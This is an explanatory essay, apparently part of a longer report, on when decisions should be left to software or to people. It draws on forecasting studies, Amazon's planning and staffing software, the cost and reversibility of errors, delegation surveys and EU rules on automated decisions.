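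Software can at least flag a possible lasting change in sales. If a model's errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, it will forecast too much eight times in a row only once in 256 attempts, so such a run suggests that sales have fallen to a new level. Among 10,000 products, though, about 39 will show such a run by chance at any given time. The company can ask a planner to look for a cause in the most valuable of the flagged products and let the software average sales over a shorter period for the rest.

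### Two studies that seem to disagree

If this account is right, people's overrides should help when they know about a lasting change and do harm when they respond to noise. Two studies of new or volatile products are a useful test because they appear to contradict each other.

Choi, Forker and colleagues (2022), in *Human in the Loop*, studied a US car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million different parts, but whose average shop has room for about 25,000. A model recommends which parts each shop should stock, and a handful of managers can override it. According to the researchers' summary in FM magazine, *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, the managers improved on the model for new parts and for parts with volatile demand, because they were better at anticipating changes in the chance that a part would sell.

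Even so, most of their overrides were probably mistakes. In the product category the researchers examined, managers overrode about 48 percent of the model's recommendations. Overrides that were probably unwise made up 38 percent of all decisions, or roughly four in five overrides. In another 10 percent of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation they might have improved.

The managers also did little to concentrate their overrides on the parts they understood best. The odds of an override were 10 percent higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and 5.71 percent higher for a part with volatile demand than for one with steady demand. Starting from an override rate of 48 percent, these differences raise the rate to only about 50 and 49 percent, respectively. Restricting overrides to new and volatile parts would probably have worked much better than letting the managers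 choose when to step in.

Some of the bad overrides came from pressure by the independent owners who run some of the shops. According to the managers, these owners watch their cash more closely and see the model as a ploy to sell them more stock. The managers overrode the model about equally often for independent and company-owned shops, but 37 percent of the overrides for independent shops were downward, meaning the manager declined to stock a part the model had recommended, compared with 7 percent for company shops. Many of those parts would probably have sold. FM magazine suggests selling on consignment, so that the owner pays for a part only when a customer buys it and has less reason to object.

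AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary from the accountancy body that sponsored the research, adds that analysts with a dedicated role in choosing the range made worse decisions than generalists. It also reports that an analyst's value depended on getting varied information the model could not capture. Generalists may get more of this information because they do several jobs.

Revilla and colleagues found that human intervention made forecasts for new products worse. In a 50-week experiment with a multinational maker of everyday goods and one of its main customers, a large online retailer in China, they randomly assigned 1,888 SKUs to three arrangements. For 873, the software produced the forecast alone. For 746, forecasters could intervene in the two main steps of a six-step process, adjusting regional shares of demand and the weight given to the retailer's own forecast.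 For the other 269, they could intervene at every step. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience.

The table gives the average forecast error as a share of actual demand, so 1.99 means forecasts missed by about twice the amount sold. The two horizons use different measures of error, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Products and horizon | Software alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
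|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Full involvement halved the error for established products 13 weeks ahead and more than doubled it for new products at both horizons. Limited involvement did best for established products two weeks ahead but had no statistically significant effect for new products. Revilla and colleagues conclude that people help most with long horizons and low uncertainty, and least with short horizons and high uncertainty.

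In the experiment, a product counted as highly uncertain if it had been on sale for less than six months. The experiment did not measure how much sales varied, so its results do not show how to handle established products with erratic sales, the kind that ABC/XYZ sends to planners. The analysis covers only the last of the 50 weeks, which fell in April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted shopping. The results for new products under full involvement also rest on few cases, only about 70 if new products made up a similar share of this group as of the whole sample (27 percent).

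The three kinds of movement explain part of the disagreement. Over 13 weeks, an established product can change in lasting ways, such as through a new marketing strategy or a move to another factory, and the forecasters could hear about these changes from colleagues before they affected sales. Over two weeks, more of the movement is noise, and the software already had the promotion schedule and the retailer's estimates.

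Car-parts merchants can ask manufacturers about early demand for a new part. The online retailer of everyday goods saw the early sales of new products itself and had been sending its estimates to the software, so its forecasters probably had less to add than the merchants did.

This explanation comes after the fact, and one result doesn't fit it well. Demand for a new product should change a good deal in 13 weeks, which should give informed people a chance to improve the forecast, yet full involvement made those forecasts much worse while limited involvement did not. The number of interventions may matter as much as the kind of movement in demand. If each adjustment adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 units, the combined error has a standard deviation of 8.5 units after two adjustments and 14.7 after six. The decisions also differed, since a manager deciding whether to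 stock a part needs to know only that demand for it is rising, but a forecaster has to estimate by how much.

Neither study recorded whether a particular override responded to noise or to a real change. A company can do so by asking for a reason with each override and later comparing the results of overrides explained by "the supplier has lost its licence" with those explained by "sales look a bit high".

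### Predicting which orders a planner will improve

A company with records of past overrides can train a model to predict, for each order, whether a planner would improve it, rather than relying on volatility to guess where planners will help. In *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025) applied this approach, which they call targeted automation, to four years of purchase orders from a large manufacturer of material-handling equipment.

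Imdahl (2023) explains the two steps in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, a presentation of an earlier version. The model first estimates the probability that a planner will improve an order. The company then chooses how high that probability must be for the order to go to a planner. Its planners changed only 3.5 percent of the software's recommendations, and some of the changes made the order worse.

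The choice depends on the value of an improvement (p), the average loss when a planner handles an order without improving it (s) and the cost of the planner's time (c). If q is the probability of an improvement, review pays when:

q > (s + c) / (p + s)

Suppose that reviewing an order takes $3 of a planner's time and saves $200 if the planner improves the order. Changes to the other orders lose an average of $1 an order, because planners leave most of them alone but damage a few. Review is then worthwhile when the probability of an improvement is above 4/201, or about 2 percent. The threshold is low because one improvement saves enough to cover many reviews that don't help.

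Once orders are automated, planners no longer see them and so give the model no new examples to learn from. Their knowledge may change while the model still reflects what they knew two years ago. Imdahl and colleagues therefore include the value of learning when they set the threshold. If each reviewed order were worth an extra $1 as training data, the threshold in the example would fall to 1.5 percent, and planners would see more orders than the immediate savings justify.

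The earlier version automated more than 70 percent of the orders. Planners changed 5.9 percent of the rest, and 47 percent of those changes were improvements, so they improved about one in 36 of the orders they reviewed. The 2025 version automates around 84 percent of recommendations and keeps three times as many of the planners' improvements as random automation would. Random automation at that rate would keep about 16 percent of them, so targeted automation seems to keep roughly half. The company loses the other improvements, but it does far less reviewing and avoids some of the planners' mistakes. The predictions stayed accurate over time despite the lost training data and large changes in the orders.

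Unlike ABC/XYZ, this approach sorts individual orders, so a planner can see one unusual order for a steady product without reviewing all its other orders. It also relies on evidence of what planners achieved, rather than on the grid's assumption that they can deal with erratic sales. But it needs several years of recorded changes and a way to tell which were improvements. A company without these can start with the corrected grid and collect the data as it goes.

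Predicting when people will override software can also improve its recommendations. Imdahl describes a warehouse where packers rejected the software's choice of box in 5.8 percent of cases, usually for a larger one. Packing took 50 percent longer when they switched. In an experiment there, a model predicted when a packer would switch and recommended the larger box from the start. Packers then switched much less often, and the estimated saving was $2.6 million.

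### Amazon's shop and Amazon's warehouses

Amazon went further than dividing orders between software and people, and set out to automate planning for nearly all its retail products. Its vendor managers used to decide how much of each supplier's products to buy, where to store them and what to pay. In 2012 senior executives began to ask whether people needed to do this. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes what followed.

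Standard machine-learning methods worked for products that sold in large numbers but not for those that sold only occasionally. Ralf Herbrich, who led the work, recalled that the methods suited perhaps 1,000 products when Amazon had 20 million. His team tested each new formula on the previous year's orders and compared the results with what the staff had ordered. Once the predictions were good enough, the vendor managers received them as advice. In 2015 the programme took the name Hands off the Wheel, and executives set targets for the share of decisions that software should make without human involvement.

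Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018) describes how overrides became rarer. At first, a manager who heard from a brand about a coming marketing campaign could easily raise the order. Later, managers had to justify each override and get a senior manager's approval for some changes, and the company's push to automate made them reluctant to try. Having to give reasons discourages small changes, which were the least useful in the studies of sales forecasts, but it also discourages busy managers who know something relevant, such as the date of a campaign.

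The vendor managers' work moved from setting quantities to finding faults in the software's inputs. TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, another excerpt from the book, describes how Amazon's software kept getting forecasts wrong for basic clothes such as white socks, which should be easy to predict. A review found 58,000 colour categories in the data, many of them spelling variants, and the forecasts recovered once staff had standardised them. A company that measured the variation its model left unexplained would have labelled the socks erratic and perhaps given them to a planner, even though the cause was untidy data.

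Former employees interviewed for these accounts say that the software became better than people, and one former vendor manager, Elaine Kwon, told Bloomberg that "it's a better model". No published figures show how much better, or for which products. Amazon also had a financial reason to automate, since it could not afford to pay people to manage 20 million products one by one.

Warehouse staffing has been harder to automate. In July 2026, Business Insider reported, citing internal documents and messages, that Amazon's warehouse managers were overriding or switching off software that decides where people should work. An earlier e-commerce newsletter item, Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), explains that one of the tools rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to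 busier ones. The internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, but Amazon calls these figures inaccurate and hypothetical.

Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) reports that some managers complained that the software reacted too strongly to a brief slowdown in packages. This treats noise as change, a mistake that very frequent checks make more likely. If 1,000 packages an hour reach an area independently of each other, the hourly count varies by about 32, or 3 percent. The count over three minutes is about 50 and varies by about 7, or 14 percent. Software that moves people whenever the three-minute count falls by a tenth will often move them for no reason.

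Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 on AutoFlow, an earlier Amazon program that recommended staffing every 15 minutes at a large warehouse near Seattle. In 2019 executives told the managers there to follow it and mostly not to intervene. At first the program overreacted to modest shifts in demand, sending people to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. Evan Shobe, a manager, said his team would have done better than the software at that stage, but that it improved with time. Engineers can fix overreaction to noise, so it is a weak reason to leave the decision with people permanently.

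Other complaints are about private information. One manager asked whether the software understood that a heavy man of 6 foot 3 would be better at some physical tasks than a small woman of 67. Others said it took workers away from urgent areas, or that its changes left packages circulating through the building instead of going out the first time. Amazon could add some of this information to the data, though recording each worker's physical abilities would raise its own problems.

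Like the car-parts managers who gave in to shop owners, Amazon's managers also had reasons to override the software that had nothing to do with whether it was wrong. A fuller account in Chinese, IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), reports that some managers wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect their productivity, and that Amazon's documents describe overstaffing and manual changes to time records that concealed hours.

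Amazon's documents conclude that recommendations alone will not change managers' behaviour, and they name strict enforcement as the goal for 2026. The company says the report's premise is wrong. It describes the tools as a pilot at a few US sites, and says that managers still make the final staffing decisions and that the complaints came from a few managers and don't reflect the current system. Amazon's longer-term aim may be more ambitious. An engineer's biography in AWS's *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics* says that a separate labour-planning platform, used at more than 100 sort centres, is driving the organisation towards fully autonomous, "hands-off-the-wheel" planning.

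According to one of the documents, Amazon can't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing it. This is partly right, because when managers change most of the recommendations, the results reflect both the algorithm's decisions and their own. But Amazon could measure it by blocking overrides only on randomly chosen shifts, as Zalando did with its managers' discounts on randomly chosen products.

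## The cost of an error and whether it can be undone

Amazon could test its staffing software on random shifts because a badly staffed shift is over in a few hours. Where an error could ruin a customer or kill a patient, many organisations leave the decision to a person, a rule that is easy to defend in public. But high stakes make any difference between the error rates of the person and the machine matter more, so they favour the person only if the person makes fewer or less serious errors.

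### A map with a moving frontier

*When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (Dhar, 2016) offers a more careful version of the rule. It places each kind of decision on a map, with predictability on the horizontal axis and the cost of an error on the vertical axis. Predictability means how much better than chance the best current systems can do.

Long-term investing is near the left edge of the map because its outcomes are almost as hard to predict as a coin toss. Card fraud detection and spam filtering are further right, and driverless cars are near the right edge because the physics of driving is mostly predictable. A spam filter's error does little harm, but a car's error can kill someone, so the car is much higher on the map.

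An upward-sloping line, the automation frontier, separates decisions that suit machines from those that suit people. The more serious an error would be, the more predictable the problem has to be before a machine should handle it. Online advertising is below the line, on the machines' side. Predicting diabetes was above it in 2016, because a missed case could result in an amputation and a false alarm could lead to needless tests and drugs.

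Decisions can cross the frontier. Better data and algorithms move a problem to the right, as Dhar expected genetic data to do for diabetes. New regulation can raise the cost of an error and move a problem up, while a law limiting liability can move it down, so a driverless car could cross the frontier without any change to its software.

The map's main weakness is that it leaves out the person's accuracy. Dhar writes that people typically do no better than chance at long-term investing, yet if errors there are expensive, the map leaves the decision to people. The table shows how much this matters. The middle column applies a simple frontier, under which software may decide only if its errors cost no more than $1 per decision on average. The last column applies the expected-cost rule, assuming the alternative is refund staff who get 3 percent of claims wrong and cost $5 per claim.

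| Cost of one error | Highest acceptable error rate for the software, with a $1 limit | Highest acceptable error rate, compared with the staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% | 53% |
| $100 | 1% | 8% |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| $100,000 | 0.001% | 3.005% |

If an organisation sets a fixed limit on the expected cost of errors per decision, the software has to become more accurate as the stakes rise. Software judged against staff who err 3 percent of the time only has to match that rate, whatever the stakes. When an error costs $100,000, an organisation that rejects software with a 1 percent error rate in favour of these staff loses about $2,000 more per decision on average. A fixed limit makes sense when the organisation could choose not to make the decision, for example by dropping a risky product, but a hospital can't stop diagnosing patients.

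### Rare disasters

An error rate doesn't measure how bad the errors are. Suppose that over 10,000 decisions a person makes 300 errors, each costing $100. Software makes 200 errors, of which 199 cost $100 each and one costs $50,000. The software is right more often, but its errors cost $69,900 in total, compared with $30,000 for the person's.

A short trial would probably miss rare, disastrous errors. If the software makes such an error once in 10,000 decisions on average, a trial of 1,000 decisions has about a 90 percent chance of including none. To be 95 percent sure that these errors are rarer than one in 10,000, an organisation would need about 30,000 decisions without one.

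Dhar considers unfamiliar situations perhaps the biggest challenge for machines that learn from data. People use common sense in bizarre situations, but nobody can be sure what a machine has learned about a situation it has never met. Dhar gives the example of a Google driverless car that had a minor accident when it met unfamiliar obstacles. Today's language models handle unfamiliar situations far better than the systems of 2016 did, but the same uncertainty remains about any particular system.

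People can make disastrous errors, just as machines can: a tired pharmacist might dispense ten times the right dose. An organisation can search its incident records for the worst errors people have made, then test both staff and software on a collection of rare and strange cases. If it checks only the software this way, the software will seem more dangerous than it is.

### The same mistake in many places

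Suppose a chain of 200 shops has a dairy manager in each, and every manager has a 1 percent chance on any day of misreading the calendar and wasting $500 of stock at their shop. The chain loses $1,000 a day on average, and rarely much more. If one program orders for every shop and has the same chance of misreading the calendar, the average loss is still $1,000 a day, but the chain loses $100,000 on about one day in a hundred and nothing on the others.

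A large chain could bear that, and an engineer can correct the software's fault in every shop at once. But some losses grow faster than the number of errors. If all 200 shops order too little milk on the same day, the wholesaler may be unable to make up the difference.

Mistakes can be worse for the people they affect when decision-makers share them. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same software, it is one in ten. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would. For many tasks, several models are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. In those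 cases, employers could use different models without losing accuracy.

Buying models from different suppliers may not make their errors independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known answers and finds that the correlations between their errors range from 0.74 to 0.82. Averaging three forecasts reduces the spread of the errors by 42 percent if the errors are independent, but by only 8 percent if their correlation is 0.78. The study suggests that the models make similar errors because they learned from much of the same text, went through similar fine-tuning and have similar designs.

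These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more than chance predicts if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. When an election result surprises everyone, all sensible forecasts are wrong, including people's. Some of the 568 answers may also have been in the models' training data. But for a company that wants a second model to check the first, the cause of the agreement matters little, because the second model will tend to miss the same cases.

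### Making errors cheaper

An organisation that can't reduce the number of errors can often reduce what each one costs. If it can undo some of them, the average cost of an error is:

share caught in time × cost of undoing it + share not caught × full cost

Suppose a company pays supplier invoices of $10,000 each and cannot recover money sent to the wrong account. Software gets 1 percent of the payments wrong, while a clerk gets 0.8 percent wrong and costs $5 per payment. The company then starts holding every payment for one day, during which automatic checks and queries from suppliers catch 90 percent of the errors. Each error caught costs $20 to correct, so the average cost of an error falls from $10,000 to $1,018.

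| Who decides | Cost per payment without the hold | Cost per payment with the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $100.00 | $10.18 |
| Clerk | $85.00 | $13.14 |

Without the hold, the clerk is worth the money, but the hold makes both options much cheaper and the software the better one, even though neither becomes more accurate. This result depends on 90 percent of errors being noticed within the day, because the rest cost as much as before. A hold also delays every correct payment, which matters if the company loses discounts for paying early.

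Caps limit the loss from errors that nobody catches. Software that may refund up to $100 can't lose more than that on one claim, but a fault could make it pay 5,000 such claims overnight and lose $500,000. The shop therefore also needs a daily cap on total refunds. Caps can also block good decisions. Zalando limited how far its algorithm could move a price, which seems to be the reason that some managers' larger discounts earned more.

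*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI agent that ran a small shop by itself for a month. The agent invented payment details and priced goods below cost. A minimum price for each item and a payment account that the agent could not change would have prevented both errors without requiring a person to approve any sale.

Trial runs reduce the cost of a fault that affects every case. If the supermarket chain lets its new software order for 2 of its 200 shops first, a calendar error by the software costs $1,000 instead of $100,000. Before that, the chain can run the software without letting it place orders, and compare its choices with the managers' orders. But a trial in March can't reveal a fault that appears only at Christmas.

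A decision may also be reversible for the organization that makes it but not for the person it affects. A lender can approve a wrongly refused loan a week later at almost no cost to itself, but by then the applicant may have lost the house. Many people never challenge a refusal, so the lender will reverse only some of its mistakes and may believe there were no others. One answer is to let software approve applications and send any it would refuse to a person. This works if wrong approvals cost little, which is more likely with refunds than with mortgages.

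Some decisions can't be delayed or undone. A car that has to brake for a child can't wait for anyone's approval. A person's errors in such cases can't be undone either, so irreversibility alone isn't a reason to leave the decision to a person. But it rules out the easiest way to learn how often the software goes wrong, which is to let it make mistakes and correct them. The evidence has to come from simulation, trials alongside people, or records of similar decisions. Without such evidence, leaving the decision to a person is the more cautious choice.

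### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some objections to automation would remain even if the software made fewer and milder errors than any person. A good way to tell whether an objection is about accuracy is to ask whether it would still apply in that case.

Accountability is a common reason for leaving decisions to people. When a decision harms someone, people want somebody to explain it, put it right and, if necessary, face punishment. Software can't be punished, but a firm can be liable for what its software does, and the manager who chose the software and set its limits can answer for it. So accountability requires a named person with the power to change or stop the system, but that person need not decide every case. Having a junior employee approve 300 cases a day may weaken accountability, since the employee takes the blame for decisions they had no time to consider.

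The right to be heard is harder to satisfy without a person. Part of its value is accuracy, because a tenant facing eviction may know something that isn't in the file. Software can now take a written statement into account. But many people would also think it wrong to take away someone's home without another human being listening to them, even if listening never changed the outcome. Others would accept a fairer and faster decision from a machine, and data on error rates can't settle this disagreement.

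Consent is different because it depends on the person affected. A patient may refuse to let software choose a treatment, and a doctor can respect that refusal without thinking it wise. Consent means less when people have no real alternative, as when every lender in a town uses the same automatic score. It means more when the organisation offers a human decision on similar terms.

Leaving a decision to a person for any of these reasons may make it less accurate. If bail judges keep the final word because defendants deserve to have a person decide, the result may be extra misconduct, as it was with most judges' overrides. A court may reasonably accept this, but it should know how much extra misconduct to expect.

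### What people want to delegate

Surveys can show how many people hold such views. For *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, published in 2019, before most people had used a language model, Lubars and Tan collected about 1,000 responses from Americans online. Each response rated one of 100 tasks on a scale from 1, where a person does the task alone, to 4, where an AI system does it alone.

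No task in the survey averaged 3.5 or more, which would have meant a preference for full automation. The most common answer was 2, where the person leads and the AI helps. Scheduling an important meeting averaged 3.0, diagnosing flu 2.4, diagnosing cancer 2.0, and jury duty and explaining a cancer diagnosis to a patient 1.4 each. People rated reading bedtime stories to their own child as less risky than scheduling the meeting, but it averaged only 1.8 because they enjoy doing it. Only about five people rated each task in each version of the survey, and they often disagreed, so the averages for single tasks are rough.

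Trust in the machine's ability predicted the answers best, with a correlation of 0.52 for tasks people would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would give to someone else. The damage a failure would do correlated only weakly with the answers, and Lubars and Tan could not distinguish that correlation from chance after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

Wheeler and colleagues ran a broader survey of 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about AI agents, which can carry out a whole task instead of only giving advice. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks, one from each area of life, such as travel, money and health. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

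| Area of life | Want AI to do none of the task | Want AI to do the entire task |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | – | 25.3% |
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Many people now want full automation of some tasks, but it is still a minority choice. On a scale from 0 (no automation) to 4 (full automation), travel had the highest average of any area, at 2.40. Many people wanted a mixture, and one wrote that an agent should arrange an appointment but ask before confirming it.

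Trust again had the strongest link with the answers. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, while people who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation. A task's effect on other people's wellbeing had no detectable independent link with the answers, so neither survey gives much support to the idea that people object to automation mainly because the stakes are high.

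The survey's respondents lean towards AI enthusiasts. All had used AI before, 62 percent had a positive view of it, and 88 percent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. The survey also asked about handing over one's own tasks, and someone who is happy for an agent to book their flights may still object when an airline's software refuses them a refund.

Neither survey measured how well people or machines did the tasks, so the answers can't show who makes fewer errors. They can help an organisation predict whether customers will use an automated service and which customers would rather deal with a person. They are also direct evidence about enjoyment and fulfilment, where people's own views are what matters.

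People can even prefer the worse decider. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* describes research suggesting that people prefer whichever method seems most likely to give a near-perfect answer, because the difference between a perfect answer and a slightly wrong one bothers them more than the same difference between two bad answers. If one forecast always misses by 10 pots of yoghurt, and another is exactly right half the time and misses by 30 the other half, the second has a larger average error of 15 pots. People may still choose it because it is sometimes exactly right. This preference is especially dangerous in high-stakes decisions, where a large error is a disaster.

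### What the law requires

In the European Union, some decisions need a person regardless of the error rate. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies. The National Law Review lists consent and necessity for a contract among the exceptions. An organisation that relies on either must still let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

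In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder for a firm to avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and gives the score to banks. SCHUFA argued that only the banks made decisions. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the involvement of bank staff did not change the result.

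Under this ruling, whether a decision is automated depends on how people use the machine's advice, whatever the arrangement is called on paper. If a score is more accurate than a bank's staff, the staff will usually do best to follow it, but the more they do, the more clearly the score is an automated decision. This gives the bank an incentive to overrule good scores more often, which might look safer legally but would make lending worse. The bank would do better to rely on one of the exceptions and offer applicants a real review.

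Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The Council announced its position on the package in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article therefore remains in force.

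The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the EU AI Act's current rule on human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 14 doesn't require a person to make each decision, so an override arrangement can satisfy it. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

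Article 14 does not apply yet. The July 2026 amending regulation (EUR-Lex) sets the start at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 14 guarantees that people can intervene, but this does not show that they catch errors when they do.

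The AI Act does not cover military systems, for which the main commitments are political. After a meeting in Lima in November 2024, the US and Chinese governments both reported that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement, not a treaty, and it includes no way to check whether either side complies. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is broader but less strict. It calls for "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

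The case for a human decision is unusually strong for nuclear weapons, largely because of the risk of error. Nobody can undo a launch or learn from trial runs, and there are no past nuclear exchanges from which to estimate a machine's error rate. Waiting is often the safest response to a doubtful warning, and a fast automatic system would remove the delay that a person's hesitation provides.

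## How soon and how clearly results are known

Automation is much safer when results are quick and clear. A supermarket that uses software to order yoghurt sees the result of each order within days, so it can count how often the software orders badly, fix the cause in every shop at once, and switch the software off if the errors keep rising. Some decisions, such as a nuclear launch, have no past cases to learn from. When results take years, a single fault can spoil thousands of decisions before anyone notices.

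Results that come quickly are not always clear. A shop can see by evening that a shelf is empty, but not how many more pots it could have sold. If the software wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may complain the next day or may just never come back.

### How long a fault can go unnoticed

Suppose refund software normally gets 2 percent of claims wrong, and an update raises the rate to 4 percent. Staff check its decisions in batches of 500. A batch contains 10 errors on average at the old rate and 20 at the new one, but both numbers vary by chance. If the shop investigates whenever it finds 16 or more errors, it will notice the fault in the first full batch after the update about 85 percent of the time. It will also investigate about 5 percent of batches checked when the error rate is still 2 percent.

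The time this takes depends on how many decisions the software makes and how many of them the staff check.

| Decisions per day | Time to collect 500 checks if staff check every decision | Time if they check 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 days | 200 days |
| 5,000 | 2.4 hours | 2 days |

The larger business needs a stricter test, because ten batches a day would give it a false alarm about every other day. It could count errors over a full day instead. A full day's decisions contain about 100 errors at the old rate and 200 at the new one, so an alarm set at 150 errors would almost never go off by mistake or miss the change. Small changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 2 to 2.5 percent takes about 6,000 checks, or four months at 50 decisions a day.

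If staff check every decision and learn at once whether it was right, the fault causes about 10 extra errors in the first 500 decisions, whatever the volume. But if results take 90 days to appear, the smaller business will make about 100 extra errors before it notices the fault, and the larger one about 9,000. Slow feedback is most dangerous at high volume, where automation saves the most staff time. Unless it can undo the errors cheaply, a business with slow results should automate a small share of its decisions first and wait for those results before adding more.

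### People need feedback too

People need to find out how their earlier decisions turned out to become good at making them. Slow results are therefore a poor reason to leave a decision to a person, though many organisations treat them as a good one.

In their 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition that develops only under certain conditions. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the person needs long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Kahneman had spent much of his career studying flaws in judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders, who made good decisions quickly and usually considered only one option. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe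 a consensus since the 1990s that expertise depends on conditions like these.

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. The test soon showed them whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors and test pilots, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and not at others.

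A person can therefore be an expert at short-term judgements but poor at long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein note that finance professionals and intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Their short-term success can make them overconfident about their long-term judgements.

People cannot tell how accurate their judgments are from how sure they feel. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could see who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless, but his conviction did not weaken.

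Quick feedback can also mislead when acting on a prediction helps make it come true. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his suspicions by feeling patients' tongues, and he spread the disease because he did not wash his hands between patients. A bank can make a similar mistake if it withdraws credit from a firm it expects to fail and then counts the failure as a correct prediction.

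Slow results are a problem for machines too. Kahneman and Klein say that an algorithm needs, among other things, a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change enough to make the algorithm obsolete. A lender that makes five-year loans knows the full results only of loans it made at least five years ago, perhaps under different interest rates.

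Where an archive of past cases exists, slow feedback handicaps people more than software. Software can learn from 50,000 finished loans in an afternoon, while a new loan officer has to wait five years to see how their first loan turns out. Kahneman and Klein recommended algorithms for approving personal loans, partly because defaults are rare and the clues to them are weak, which makes consistency especially valuable. The loan officers in China who seemed to improve on an AI system do not contradict this, because their gains were linked to facts they had learned in interviews.

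Consistency can help even when there are no results to learn from. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment from 1970 in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and tried it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they gave the same answer to the same facts every time. Goldberg needed the true diagnoses to score the formulas, but not to build them. An organisation could therefore build such a formula for a decision whose results are years away, though it would copy any mistake that the person makes regularly.

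If neither the person nor the machine does better than chance, the expected-cost rule favours whichever is cheaper, usually the machine. The better argument for using people in such cases is that their mistakes differ, so no single mistaken theory affects every applicant for five years.

### Results that never arrive

Some results are never known. When a lender refuses a loan, no one learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The same thing happens when a bank blocks a suspicious payment or an employer rejects a job applicant.

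Selective labels can make a fault look like an improvement. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them, or 5 percent, default. A stricter version of the software then approves only 400 of those 600, and 12 default. The default rate in the lender's records has fallen to 3 percent, but 182 of the 200 newly rejected applicants would have repaid. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $6,000, the stricter version saves $108,000 by avoiding 18 defaults but gives up $182,000 in earnings.

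When lending software refuses an applicant, the lender doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid, so checking more of the software's decisions would not show whether it is too strict. Retraining the software may not help either, since its new data come only from people it approved. The lender can get the missing results by approving a few of the refused applicants at random, perhaps for smaller loans to limit the cost. If most of them repay, the software is too strict.

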